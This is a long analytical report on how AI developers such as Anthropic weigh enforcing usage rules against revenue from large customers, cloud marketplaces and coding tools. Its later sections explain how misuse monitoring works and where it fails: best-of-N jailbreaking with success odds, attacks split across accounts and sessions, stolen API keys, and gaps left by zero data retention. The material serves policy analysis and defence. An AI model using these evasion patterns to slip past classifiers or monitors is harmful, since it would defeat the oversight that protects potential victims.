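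The balance of bargaining power looked different in the summer of 2025, when Cursor and GitHub Copilot were Anthropic's two largest customers and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was only $1.4 billion. A year later, quarterly revenue was twelve times as high, so a customer whose spending hadn't changed would have fallen to a twelfth of its former share of revenue. Anthropic had also built up its own coding product and raised a great deal of cash. Over the same period, Cursor gained an owner that trains frontier models, and cheap open-weight models improved.

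Each side therefore came to need the other less. A large tool maker can now make a more credible threat to leave, but its departure would hurt Anthropic less than it would have in 2025. Smaller intermediaries, with no model of their own and no rich owner, have gained much less from these changes, and the developer holds most of the bargaining power over them.

On bargaining power alone, OpenAI and Google should find it easier than Anthropic to be strict with a coding tool. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, by Sacra's count, which gives OpenAI a large business that doesn't pass through other companies' products. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising, so losing a coding tool as a customer would barely affect its revenue.

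### What a bad case could cost

Developers have a motive to enforce their rules because a scandal, lawsuit or government action could harm the rest of their business. Sacra notes that Anthropic warned investors that catastrophic liabilities could exceed its insurance. A government can also stop a developer from selling a model to anyone. In June 2026, after a US government order against Anthropic's most advanced models, Fortune (2026) reported that cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue.

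That order targeted the models themselves, not a customer's misuse of them, so it shows how expensive government action can be but not that lax enforcement would provoke it. Good behaviour doesn't guarantee protection from government action either. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic until a judge, in August 2026, called this illegal retaliation for the company's criticism of the Trump administration and ordered it reversed (The Information, *U.S. Judge Orders Pentagon to Rescind Blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

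Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, a scandal could also reduce its market value, which Sacra puts at $1.5 trillion. If a ransomware attack traced to Claude lowered the share price by 1%, shareholders would lose $15 billion, thirty times what the $500 million customer pays in a year.

Losing the customer could lower the share price too. Investors value Anthropic at about 19 times its run-rate revenue of $80 billion, so if they applied the same multiple to $500 million of lost revenue, the company's value would fall by about $9.4 billion. The scandal would still cost more, but by a ratio much smaller than thirty to one. The lost revenue is also certain, while the scandal may never happen. A developer that looks mainly at its share price could reasonably decide either way.

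Making an exception for one customer also encourages others to ask for one. If Anthropic lets one coding tool keep a suspicious account open for a month, the next tool maker it suspends can ask for a month too. A developer that spares one tool and suspends its rival will seem to be playing favorites, which is especially awkward for a company that sells a coding tool itself. But the pressure to be consistent depends on customers finding out how the developer has treated others, and a quiet agreement to overlook something may never become public.

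### Who could overrule an enforcement decision

If Anthropic suspended its $500 million customer and the share price fell, shareholders might accuse the directors of throwing money away. The company's legal form would give the directors an unusual defence. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh other interests alongside shareholders' profits. These include the purpose stated in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, directors who balance these interests meet their duty to shareholders if the decision was informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved it. The directors could tell a court that they had weighed the lost revenue against the risk of ransomware shutting down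 hospitals.

A public benefit charter is meant to let directors turn down a very high offer if they think the buyer would be the wrong owner. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the value of this protection with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in an interview for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner.

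But the sale of a whole company is a special case. Directors of ordinary companies already have wide discretion over everyday business, and they could defend suspending a customer as a way to protect the company's reputation. The public benefit form adds to that discretion only when enforcement would cost shareholders money even in the long run.

The same freedom protects a lenient decision. Directors who kept the customer could argue that a cutoff would have hurt a million innocent users, and a court would probably accept that too. Ortutay reported that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. People harmed by a lenient decision can't use the charter to challenge it, because Delaware lets only shareholders sue to enforce the balancing duty.

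Anthropic's shareholders would also struggle to replace the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven. Zinner reported that the founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, which decides the other three seats. The company said investors who bought ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

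Two of Anthropic's largest shareholders, Amazon and Google, are also intermediaries that sell Claude through their cloud marketplaces. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%. Their shares carry no vote on general matters, so neither company can remove directors who suspended one of its cloud customers. Zinner notes that suppliers have other rights under their computing and financing contracts, but says this doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

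It is hard to judge how independent the trust would be in a serious conflict. In a post on the forum LessWrong shortly before the listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust, but presumed that the trust agreement, which is not public, contained some such mechanism. After reading the S-1, the commentator Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also called the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. According to Lichtenberg, its four current trustees are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

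OpenAI's history shows that formal power can count for little when employees and investors object. Its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. That fight was over who ran the company, and staff are unlikely to revolt over one suspended customer. But Anthropic's employees also own shares, and a long series of costly decisions would test their patience.

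Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the listing that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Mowshowitz found much less of this in the S-1, where he thinks Anthropic presents itself to investors as close to a normal company and plays down both the danger of AI and its willingness to "pay real costs for safety". Even if he is right about the tone, it may not be cause for worry, since a company can be willing to bear costs that it would rather not advertise to people buying its shares. The S-1's warning that enforcement could slow growth would also make it harder for shareholders to claim that a costly suspension had surprised them.

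All of these protections operate at board level, and a board is unlikely to hear about most suspicious accounts. The trust can block some company decisions as well as choose directors, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). But if a safety analyst and an account manager agree only to send a large customer a warning, there is no decision for the trustees to block or the directors to defend.

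## How concentrated the revenue is

Anthropic depends on other companies in three ways that news reports often confuse. A handful of customers pay it very large sums. Amazon, Google and Microsoft bring it many more customers through their cloud marketplaces, and they also supply much of the computing capacity it needs. Anthropic has a reason to enforce its usage rules leniently against any company it fears losing as a customer or supplier, but figures on customer concentration measure only its dependence on customers.

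### The two big customers of 2025

In August 2025 VentureBeat reported, citing unnamed sources, that Cursor and GitHub Copilot brought Anthropic about $1.2 billion in revenue. That is 30% of the $4 billion revenue milestone mentioned in the article, which is listed in Longterm Wiki's *VentureBeat - Anthropic Customer Concentration*. But VentureBeat also called it nearly a quarter of Anthropic's income, which implies a total of about $5 billion.

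The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), cited The Information as the source for the claim that Anthropic's two largest customers contributed $1.2 billion when its annualised revenue was about $4 billion. Some investors reportedly guessed that the two were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. QbitAI found the guess reasonable because Cursor had said that its higher-priced plans depended on multi-year partnerships with Anthropic and other developers, and GitHub had made one of the Claude models available to all Copilot users.

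The $4 billion is run-rate revenue. Anthropic was growing so fast that it recorded only $4.585 billion for all of 2025, although Sacra puts its run-rate at $9 billion by the end of the year. The $1.2 billion is therefore 30% of the mid-2025 run-rate, 26% of the year's recorded revenue and 13% of the December run-rate. If the $1.2 billion was also annualised, 30% is the fairest figure because it compares amounts from the same time.

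A run-rate also assumes that customers will keep spending at the latest month's pace. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converted a later run-rate of $65 billion back into one month's actual revenue, about $5.4 billion.

Anthropic's accounts give firmer amounts than the press reports but don't name the customers. Two customers each supplied 12% of its 2025 revenue, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), a Chinese report on a confidential draft of the S-1. That is about $550 million each, or $1.1 billion together. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a customer supplies 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. Since $1.1 billion is close to the earlier $1.2 billion, the press reports and the filing probably describe the same two customers, though the similar totals don't confirm who they are.

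### The five largest customers in 2026

No customer supplied more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Sacra reports from the amended S-1, and the five largest together supplied about 25%. In the third quarter, customers outside the top five supplied 79%, which leaves 21% for the five. Their share in the first half of the year follows by subtraction:

- Nine months: 25% of $33.24 billion is $8.31 billion.
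- Third quarter: 21% of $16.96 billion is $3.56 billion.
- First half: the remaining $4.75 billion is 29% of $16.29 billion.

This assumes that the same five customers led in both periods. If another company entered the top five in the third quarter, the nine-month leaders must have supplied less than 21% of revenue in that quarter and more than 29% before it. So 29% is a minimum, except that rounding in the published percentages could put the result anywhere from about 28% to 31%.

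The share fell even though the five spent more. On the same assumption, their payments rose from an average of $2.4 billion a quarter in the first half to $3.6 billion in the third quarter. Everyone else's payments more than doubled, from $5.8 billion a quarter to $13.4 billion.

The five customers now pay an average of about $710 million each per quarter, or 4% of Anthropic's revenue. The largest could pay twice that and still account for less than 10% of revenue. Even the two customers of 2025 were below the 15% threshold in the Australian guidance for auditors.

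Anthropic has many large customers beyond the top five. Rijo reported that about 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous twelve months, and that more than 1,900 had each brought in over $1 million. Existing customers were spending, on average, about nine times what they had spent a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900%. A salesperson may therefore want to protect a $10 million account because it could grow much larger.

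### What Ramp's 80% measures

Ramp's claim that 1% of customers bring OpenAI and Anthropic 80% of their enterprise revenue is based only on spending by its own clients, businesses whose card and bill payments it handles. The figure sounds much more alarming than a top-five share of 21%, but it leaves out consumer subscriptions and probably misses most purchases through cloud marketplaces, which would look like payments to Amazon or Google.

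The top 1% of customers can also be a lot of companies. If a developer had 100,000 business customers, the top 1% would be 1,000 companies, each supplying 0.08% of the revenue on average. Losing a customer of that size would hardly affect the developer's revenue.

Anthropic's own figures show revenue even more concentrated than Ramp's do. According to Sacra, about 11,900 of Anthropic's roughly 40 million customers, or about 0.03%, each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, and together they supplied 74% of its revenue. But they paid only $2.2 million each on average, so losing a hundred customers of that size would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about 0.6%.

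Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports, under the heading "Enterprise Concentration", that 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. This figure doesn't measure dependence on a few large customers, since the revenue could be spread across many small businesses.

### Selling through the cloud companies

About a tenth of Anthropic's sales went through cloud marketplaces in 2023, and almost half do today. The table combines the shares reported by 金融界 and in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) with revenue figures from Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026).

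| Period | Recorded revenue | Share sold through cloud marketplaces | Amount sold through them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | about $4.5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | about $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 47% | about $2.16 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.286 billion | 48% | about $7.8 billion |

The 2025 figure of 47% covers revenue that went through Amazon and Google. The 2026 figure of 48% also includes Microsoft, according to Sing Tao Daily's *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (2026), so Amazon and Google's combined share may have fallen.

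When a customer buys Claude on a marketplace, the cloud company collects the payment, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Reuters calculated that these fees came to about $351 million in 2025, or 16 cents of every marketplace dollar, as repeated in 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*.

That rate may be out of date. Sing Tao Daily reported that Anthropic paid its channel partners $2.7 billion more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. If the whole increase was marketplace fees, those fees had reached at least 35 cents per dollar. The partners may include others besides the three cloud companies, so the marketplace rate could be lower.

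Anthropic gives up less profit when it cuts off a customer that buys through a cloud marketplace, because the marketplace keeps part of the revenue as a fee. In the decision rule, the threshold for the hypothetical $500 million customer was 15%, based on a 50% margin. A 16% marketplace fee would reduce the margin to 34% and the threshold to about 10%. A 35% fee would reduce the margin to 15% and the threshold to 4.5%. The cloud company would lose its fee if the customer were cut off, so it also has a reason to want the customer to stay.

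Amazon and Google also hold some of Anthropic's money for a while. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and the two cloud companies were responsible for collecting 60% of that, up from 42% a year earlier. The 60% is higher than their 47% share of sales, perhaps because many direct customers pay by card and owe nothing afterward. Anthropic warned that disputes or delays in collection could hurt its cash flow, 金融界 reported.

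### Why a marketplace is not one customer

Amazon and Google collect much of Anthropic's revenue, but most of that money comes from other companies that buy Claude through them. Suppose 1,000 businesses each buy $1 million of Claude a year through Amazon's Bedrock service. Amazon then handles $1 billion a year, but if Anthropic suspends one of the businesses for writing malware, Anthropic loses at most $1 million a year and still sells to the other 999.

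Anthropic counts businesses that buy through Amazon's and Google's marketplaces as its own customers because it contracts with them directly. If the filing had counted each marketplace as one customer, at least one of Amazon and Google would have accounted for at least 23.5% of 2025 revenue. The largest customers it listed each accounted for 12%.

The marketplace share and the top-five share also overlap, so adding 48% to 25% would count some revenue twice. If a coding tool is one of the top five customers and buys all its Claude access on Bedrock, its spending counts toward both shares.

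Amazon could still use its position as a sales channel by no longer offering Claude or by steering buyers towards a competing model. Some customers would then move to Google's marketplace or Anthropic's own API to keep using Claude, while others would stay with Amazon, where they already have data and contracts. Amazon is unlikely to do either to protect a single small account, since it would give up its fees on all the others. It would be more likely to do so for a company that also spends billions on its other services.

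### The dispute over gross accounting

When Anthropic sells through a cloud company's marketplace, it records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's fee as a marketing cost. On a $100 sale with a $16 fee, it reports $100 of revenue and $16 of expense. Under net accounting, it would report $84 of revenue and the same profit. Anthropic's method, gross accounting, therefore makes the company look larger.

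Anthropic can count the full price of a sale as revenue if it is the "principal", meaning it controls the service before the customer receives it, but only its own share if it is an agent helping someone else sell. Anthropic says it is the principal because it sets the price and delivers the service. OpenAI told investors and employees that counting the full price inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to a June 2026 Reuters report cited by 龙. Anthropic replied that it followed established accounting rules.

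The disputed amount for 2025 totals $351 million, so "billions" can't refer to that year's recorded revenue. It could refer to 2026, when partner fees rose by $2.7 billion in six months, or to a run-rate that multiplies a large recent month by twelve. An opponent of gross accounting could also point out that Amazon and Google host and manage Claude on Bedrock and Vertex, which makes it less clear who delivers the service.

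Net accounting would change the concentration figures modestly. Anthropic's 2025 revenue would fall to about $4.23 billion, and the marketplaces' share of it would fall from 47% to 43%. If the two largest customers bought directly, each one's share would rise from 12% to 13%. For the first half of 2026, subtracting $2.7 billion of fees would lower the marketplaces' share from 48% to about 38%. The choice of accounting method distorts comparisons between developers more, because two companies with identical sales can report different revenue if one uses gross accounting and the other net.

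### Investors, suppliers, sellers and rivals

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes, and Google had invested about $23 billion, according to Sing Tao Daily. Both companies sell Claude, supply Anthropic with computing capacity under very large long-term commitments, and compete with it in AI. Microsoft is also a supplier, seller and rival. The cloud companies are also Anthropic's customers, according to 金融界's report on the filing.

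Anthropic presents these ties as a strength, because the cloud companies' sales forces reach customers that it would struggle to reach alone. It also concedes that the ties can create conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing. The cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which might influence how much capacity they give it or how hard they promote its models. Moving Anthropic's work to another cloud would take a lot of time and money.

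A customer that also supplies Anthropic can put pressure on it in ways that an ordinary customer can't. Suppose a bank and Google each account for 3% of Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic suspects misuse on both accounts. If the bank objects to an investigation, it can take away its 3%. Google could do that and also become less helpful about the next delivery of chips. The two accounts would still look equally important in the concentration figures.

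Cursor's share of revenue also understates what Anthropic could lose in a dispute with it, because Cursor's owner, SpaceX, supplies Anthropic with computing power.

The investments partly offset this. Fortune (2026) put the paper value of Amazon's stake at about $74 billion, based on a valuation of Anthropic that later rose several times over. Rijo noted that in one quarter of 2026 Amazon booked more income from this investment than from its advertising business. A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon about $2.2 billion on paper, given the stake it held after the listing. Amazon would lose money if it withheld computing from Anthropic to win a dispute over one customer, or if a misuse scandal brought the share price down.

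### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI filed confidentially for its own IPO in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and doesn't appear to have published a prospectus since. Without one, outsiders can't calculate how much of OpenAI's revenue comes from its five largest customers or how much comes through cloud marketplaces. Ramp's percentage covers both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't isolate the few largest accounts.

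Microsoft receives a fifth of OpenAI's revenue under a revenue-sharing agreement, according to market watchers cited in *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026). OpenAI pays this money out, so the figure doesn't mean that Microsoft accounts for a fifth of OpenAI's sales. Anthropic paid Amazon and Google fees of less than 8% of its total revenue in 2025. In the first half of 2026, its payments to channel partners were at least 17% of revenue, close to the fifth that OpenAI pays Microsoft.

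Sharing revenue with Microsoft lowers OpenAI's stake in any one customer. If Microsoft takes 20 cents of every dollar a coding tool pays, OpenAI loses only the other 80 cents, less the cost of serving the tool, when it ends the tool's access. OpenAI's large consumer business also makes it less likely that a few intermediaries dominate its revenue, though its API business could still depend heavily on them.

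Google depends less on outside companies. It sells Gemini through its own cloud service, runs the models on chips it designed and can build them into its search engine, office software and Android, as Sacra notes. It therefore doesn't need to pay another company for a marketplace listing, and no cloud supplier could retaliate against it by withholding capacity. A few customers could still account for most Gemini API revenue, but Alphabet's total revenue is too large and too mixed to show whether they do. The sales target of the team that runs the API may matter more to enforcement decisions than Alphabet's total revenue, and meeting that target could depend heavily on an account too small for Alphabet's shareholders to notice.

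### How far the premise still holds

Anthropic relied heavily on revenue from two coding tools in 2025, if the investors guessed the names correctly, but it no longer does. It could now survive the loss of any single customer. Even if its five largest customers had paid nothing in the third quarter of 2026, it would still have taken in $13.4 billion, more than its entire revenue in the second quarter.

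Yet a decision to cut off a large customer now puts more money at stake. The decision rule depends on how many dollars the customer pays, not on its share of revenue. With the invented margin and rate of returning business used earlier, cutting off one of the 2025 customers, at $550 million a year, was worthwhile once the chance of a $1 billion loss passed 16.5%. An average top-five customer in the third quarter was paying at a rate of $2.85 billion a year, which raises the threshold to about 85%.

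The threshold falls back to 6% if a breach would cost $15 billion, which is 1% of Anthropic's market value. A developer that expects a scandal to hurt its share price could therefore still be strict with its largest customers, but one that counts only fines and legal costs would have more reason to be lenient than it had in 2025.

Losing such an account would also change profit by a larger percentage than revenue. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Without an average top-five customer, it would have lost $710 million in revenue. If it had saved half that amount in serving costs, its operating loss would have grown to about $920 million. Managers reporting quarterly results to new shareholders would notice that difference, even though the customer supplied only 4% of sales.

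The revenue at risk from enforcement may not come from the top five customers. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That revenue could have come from one very large customer or from thousands of small ones. If it came from small ones, Anthropic could cut them off one at a time without losing a noticeable sum on any single decision.

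## How much developers can see of what end users do

The arguments about revenue and bargaining power assume that a developer learns of a breach and then decides what to do about it, but developers may never learn of many breaches. If nobody at Anthropic knows that fifty of a coding tool's users are writing ransomware, the amount the tool's maker pays has no effect on enforcement. A lack of sanctions against large intermediaries may therefore show that developers don't know about breaches, rather than that they are lenient.

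Many companies want a supplier that keeps no copy of their data, in some cases partly because of legal duties, so developers have agreed to store nothing for them. When a tool maker sends all its users' requests through one account, even a complete copy wouldn't identify an individual user, such as an engineer at an insurance company. Much of the work that goes into an attack also looks like ordinary programming. The most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), so checking each exchange separately and then discarding it isn't enough.

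Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that each of the fifty criminals asks the tool for a program that encrypts every file in a folder, and that one in a thousand honest users asks for the same thing to make secure backups. About 1,050 people have made the request, and fewer than 5% of them are criminals. Suppose that all fifty later ask how to delete a computer's backup copies, as does one in a hundred of the honest users who wanted the encryption program. Only about 60 people have made both requests, and 50 of them, or 83%, are writing ransomware. A developer that can connect the two requests has good grounds to investigate those 60 people, while one that can't has only weak grounds to suspect any of the 1,050 who asked for the encryption program.

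However, developers have some control over what they see. Anthropic decides who gets a zero data retention agreement, and it could refuse to supply a tool maker that won't tell its users apart. If it avoids being stricter for fear of losing sales, then how little it sees of end users is a result of depending on customers. The commentary *Fable 5, why retention is the new normal* predicts that the risk of misuse will outweigh the risk of losing sales, and that every developer of frontier models will end up storing customers' text to look for misuse.

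### What each route shows the developer

Anthropic sees most in its own apps, where it receives each conversation together with the account it came from. It already kept both for safety purposes before it tightened its rules for businesses in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. In 2025 its consumer terms let it keep a conversation that broke the rules for up to two years, and the scores from its safety software for up to seven. On its own services it also compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known child-abuse images. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says it reported 5,005 pieces of content to the US clearing house for such material in the second half of 2025. But accounts don't correspond one-to-one with people. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the same six months, and a single spammer may have opened hundreds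 of them.

A business that uses the API sends Anthropic the same text without the names. Anthropic usually stores it for 30 days. With Anthropic's approval, a customer can have zero data retention instead, but Anthropic may still store text where the law requires it or to combat misuse. It also keeps the results from its safety classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of prohibited use. The agreement does not cover the statistics that a customer can choose to collect on its engineers' use of Claude Code, and it may not cover what Anthropic passes to outside websites during a web search.

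Other developers have offered similar terms. In 2025 OpenAI kept API traffic for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse and let approved customers opt out. Google kept traffic on the Gemini API for 55 days. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, ran its own abuse monitoring there and did not pass customers' prompts to OpenAI.

Companies that make coding tools have tended to buy model access on the most private terms available, because their customers' source code is valuable. In 2025 Cursor offered a privacy mode backed by zero data retention agreements with the developers whose models it used, and GitHub had such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for Copilot. Under these agreements, the model developer's computers had to process an engineer's request to answer it, but the developer kept no copy.

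Developers can see more of what users do on some cloud services than on others. Amazon, for example, offers Claude through two services. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles stored data just as it does for direct API customers, but on Bedrock it doesn't receive the text that users and Claude exchange. *Data retention*, documentation from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lists Claude Opus 4.8 among the models for which Amazon doesn't store that text either. So if someone uses Opus 4.8 to write ransomware through a coding tool on Bedrock, neither Amazon nor Anthropic will have stored the text, though the tool's maker may have.

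Anthropic's more powerful Fable models are an exception, but a narrower one than its stated right to review "Covered Models" traffic suggests. At the June launch, in a post quoted in the forum thread *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic*, Amazon told customers that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary" once they opted in, but Anthropic said in its own policy that the data would stay in the customer's AWS environment. Amazon now says in its documentation that it keeps the text for up to 30 days, that its own staff may review it, and that it shares none of it with model developers. An older setting that permitted sharing still exists but has no effect.

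On Bedrock, Anthropic can require that someone keep a record of what end users do, but Amazon reads that record and has its own fees to protect.

The table sets out the position for Claude. A coding tool falls under whichever of the business routes its maker uses.

| Route | What Anthropic receives | Who stores the text | Which people may read it | Can Anthropic tell end users apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
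| Claude's consumer apps | Text and the user's account | Anthropic | Anthropic's reviewers | Yes, by account |
| API, standard terms | Text and the customer's account | Anthropic, usually for 30 days | Anthropic's reviewers | Only if the customer labels them |
| API, zero data retention | Text while Claude answers, then only classifier results | Nobody, apart from legal and misuse cases | Normally nobody | Only if the customer labels them |
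| API, Fable models | Text and the customer's account | Anthropic, for at least 30 days | A few approved reviewers, after a flag for serious harm | Only if the customer labels them |
| Bedrock, Opus 4.8 | No text | Nobody | Nobody | No |
| Bedrock, Fable 5 and 5.1 | No text | Amazon, for up to 30 days | Amazon's reviewers | No |

Each extra company in the chain makes it harder for the developer to see what end users do. If an insurer gives its engineers a tool that runs on another company's tool, and that company buys from Anthropic, even that company may know only the insurer, not the engineers. The same applies to government work that passes through a contractor, such as the US military's use of Claude.

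### What works without stored text

A developer can check a request while answering it. A classifier screens the request, and often the answer, and can stop the exchange before the user sees anything. Software that uses an API normally resends the earlier part of a conversation with each new message, because the model doesn't retain it. The classifier can therefore check the whole conversation, but not the same person's previous conversations.

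These checks can be very effective against a known jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. The US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 after someone found one. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Anthropic then added a classifier that blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. When Fable 5's safeguards catch a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, they can also pass it to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

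Anthropic keeps classifier results even under zero data retention, so it can count how often its classifiers flag each account. Those counts would expose a small company whose whole business is fraud, but they would probably miss the fifty. In the example, honest users of the coding tool make about 1,000 suspicious requests for encryption software, and the fifty raise the total to 1,050. A count that size often changes by 30 or more from month to month by chance alone, so an extra 50 wouldn't stand out. Total volume and spending are even less useful, since fifty people hardly affect a million users' traffic.

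Counting becomes far more useful if the tool maker labels its users. Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs both have an optional field where a customer can send an identifier for the person behind each request. The identifier can be a scrambled version of a username, so the developer can follow one person's requests without learning who they are. Anthropic could then store, for each identifier, only the alarms that person's requests had set off. The 60 people who asked for both the encryption program and the deletion of backups would appear on a short list, and Anthropic would not have to keep any of their code.

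Labels could also make sanctions fairer by sparing most of the 999,950 innocent users. OpenAI introduced its current version of the label field in 2025 partly so that it could block one abusive person instead of a customer's entire organisation.

But the developer has to trust the labels. A tool maker can, deliberately or carelessly, leave the field empty or give the same person a new code every day, and the developer can't easily check. A user can also open several accounts with the tool. Tool makers also use privacy as a selling point. Cognition, which makes an AI software engineer, endorsed Anthropic's latest safeguards on the grounds that "customer data and identities never leave our side". A tool maker that makes this promise has little reason to fill in the field unless the developer requires it.

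### What gets lost between requests

Stored classifier scores cover only the kinds of misuse the classifier was built to detect at the time. If Anthropic learns in March that criminals have been using a new method since February, it can search stored text for earlier cases. If it kept only the scores, it can do very little, because no classifier in February was built to detect that method.

Anthropic gives best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of an attack that can't be recognised from a single request. The attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, such as versions with odd spelling or scrambled capitals, hoping one gets through. If a safeguard stops 99% of the variations and the attempts are independent, the attacker has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts and 95% within 300. Real attempts aren't fully independent, so the true odds may be lower. Anyone who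 saw the whole series would recognise the attack at once, but if the attacker divided it among twenty accounts, each account would have only five to fifteen failures.

Real operations have also used more than one session. In September 2026 Anthropic described an attack on about 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). A classifier might detect one agent testing a login page and another sorting a list of files, both normal jobs for security staff.

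If a criminal steals a bank's API key, the password that its software uses to reach Claude, the criminal's requests arrive on an honest customer's account and may not ask for anything that looks forbidden. To detect the theft, Anthropic would have to notice that the account was behaving unusually, which requires some record of its usual behavior.

Storage doesn't remove all of these difficulties. An attacker can spread a project over more than 30 days, or use Claude for half of it and an OpenAI model for the rest. In the second case, neither developer can see the whole project, however much it stores, unless the two share information about their customers.

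Looking for patterns in stored text catches some of what checks on individual conversations miss. In late 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Claude first summarises each conversation in a sample, including details such as its topic and language. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group, leaving out personal details. The system drops groups with too few people, Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information, and analysts see only the groups that pass. With Clio, Anthropic found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked alarming.

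Clio's design also makes it poor at finding rare misuse. It drops small groups to protect privacy, and fifty misusers among a million people may be too few to form a group. If they end up in a larger group, it may well be labelled something like "file encryption scripts" and consist mainly of honest programmers.

Anthropic has used similar methods for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. The first report, in February 2025, covered only its consumer app. In September 2025, Anthropic added a million exchanges from its own API. It classified 77% of these as automation, in which the user hands over a whole task, compared with about half of the conversations in the app. The app was therefore a poor guide to business use. The API sample left out Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and it is probably an imperfect guide to those marketplaces because use may differ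 there too. It also couldn't include text that had not been kept. OpenAI's large 2025 study of ChatGPT covered consumer plans but not business accounts or the API.

The published studies therefore provide the most information about the people developers could already see, and little about what end users do through the largest intermediaries.

### Anthropic's retention rule for its Fable models

In 2026, Anthropic tried to see more of what end users do. On 9 June it released Fable 5, which any customer could buy, and Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and is open only to approved partners. It required that every request to these models and every answer be stored for 30 days, on every platform that offered them. Most customers noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their text. The rule affected customers with zero data retention, and Forrester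 noted that it overrode their existing agreements.

Anthropic's reason was that it needed to compare requests over time. It promised that employees could open a conversation only at the customer's written request or after a flag for potential serious harm. A small group of approved reviewers would use software that prevented copying, and a record they couldn't alter would show each time they opened a conversation. Anthropic would delete the text after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required keeping it longer.

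What a company had to do to comply depended on the platform. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that a company using Anthropic's API could allow storage for one project, which Anthropic calls a workspace, and keep zero data retention for the rest. On Microsoft's cloud, it needed a separate subscription. On Bedrock, it had to send a command permitting Amazon's staff to review its text, because Amazon offered no on-screen setting at launch. Administrators could also forbid that permission throughout the organisation, which would prevent anyone there from using Fable on Bedrock.

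Customers disliked the rule. Microsoft, which sells Claude, told its own employees the day after the launch not to use Fable 5 for work, according to Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk*. Runtime's *Anthropic's Fable a cautionary tale* suggested the decision might mark a turning point in Anthropic's relationship with business users. Anthropic later acknowledged that many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models on these terms. For example, a law firm that has promised to keep a client's documents confidential can't easily let a software supplier's safety team see them.

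On 20 August Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let customers hold the stored text themselves. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) objected that this wouldn't restore zero data retention, because a copy would still be compulsory. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* noted that OpenAI announced a similar arrangement the same month. Anthropic relented on 1 September, twelve weeks after the rule took effect.

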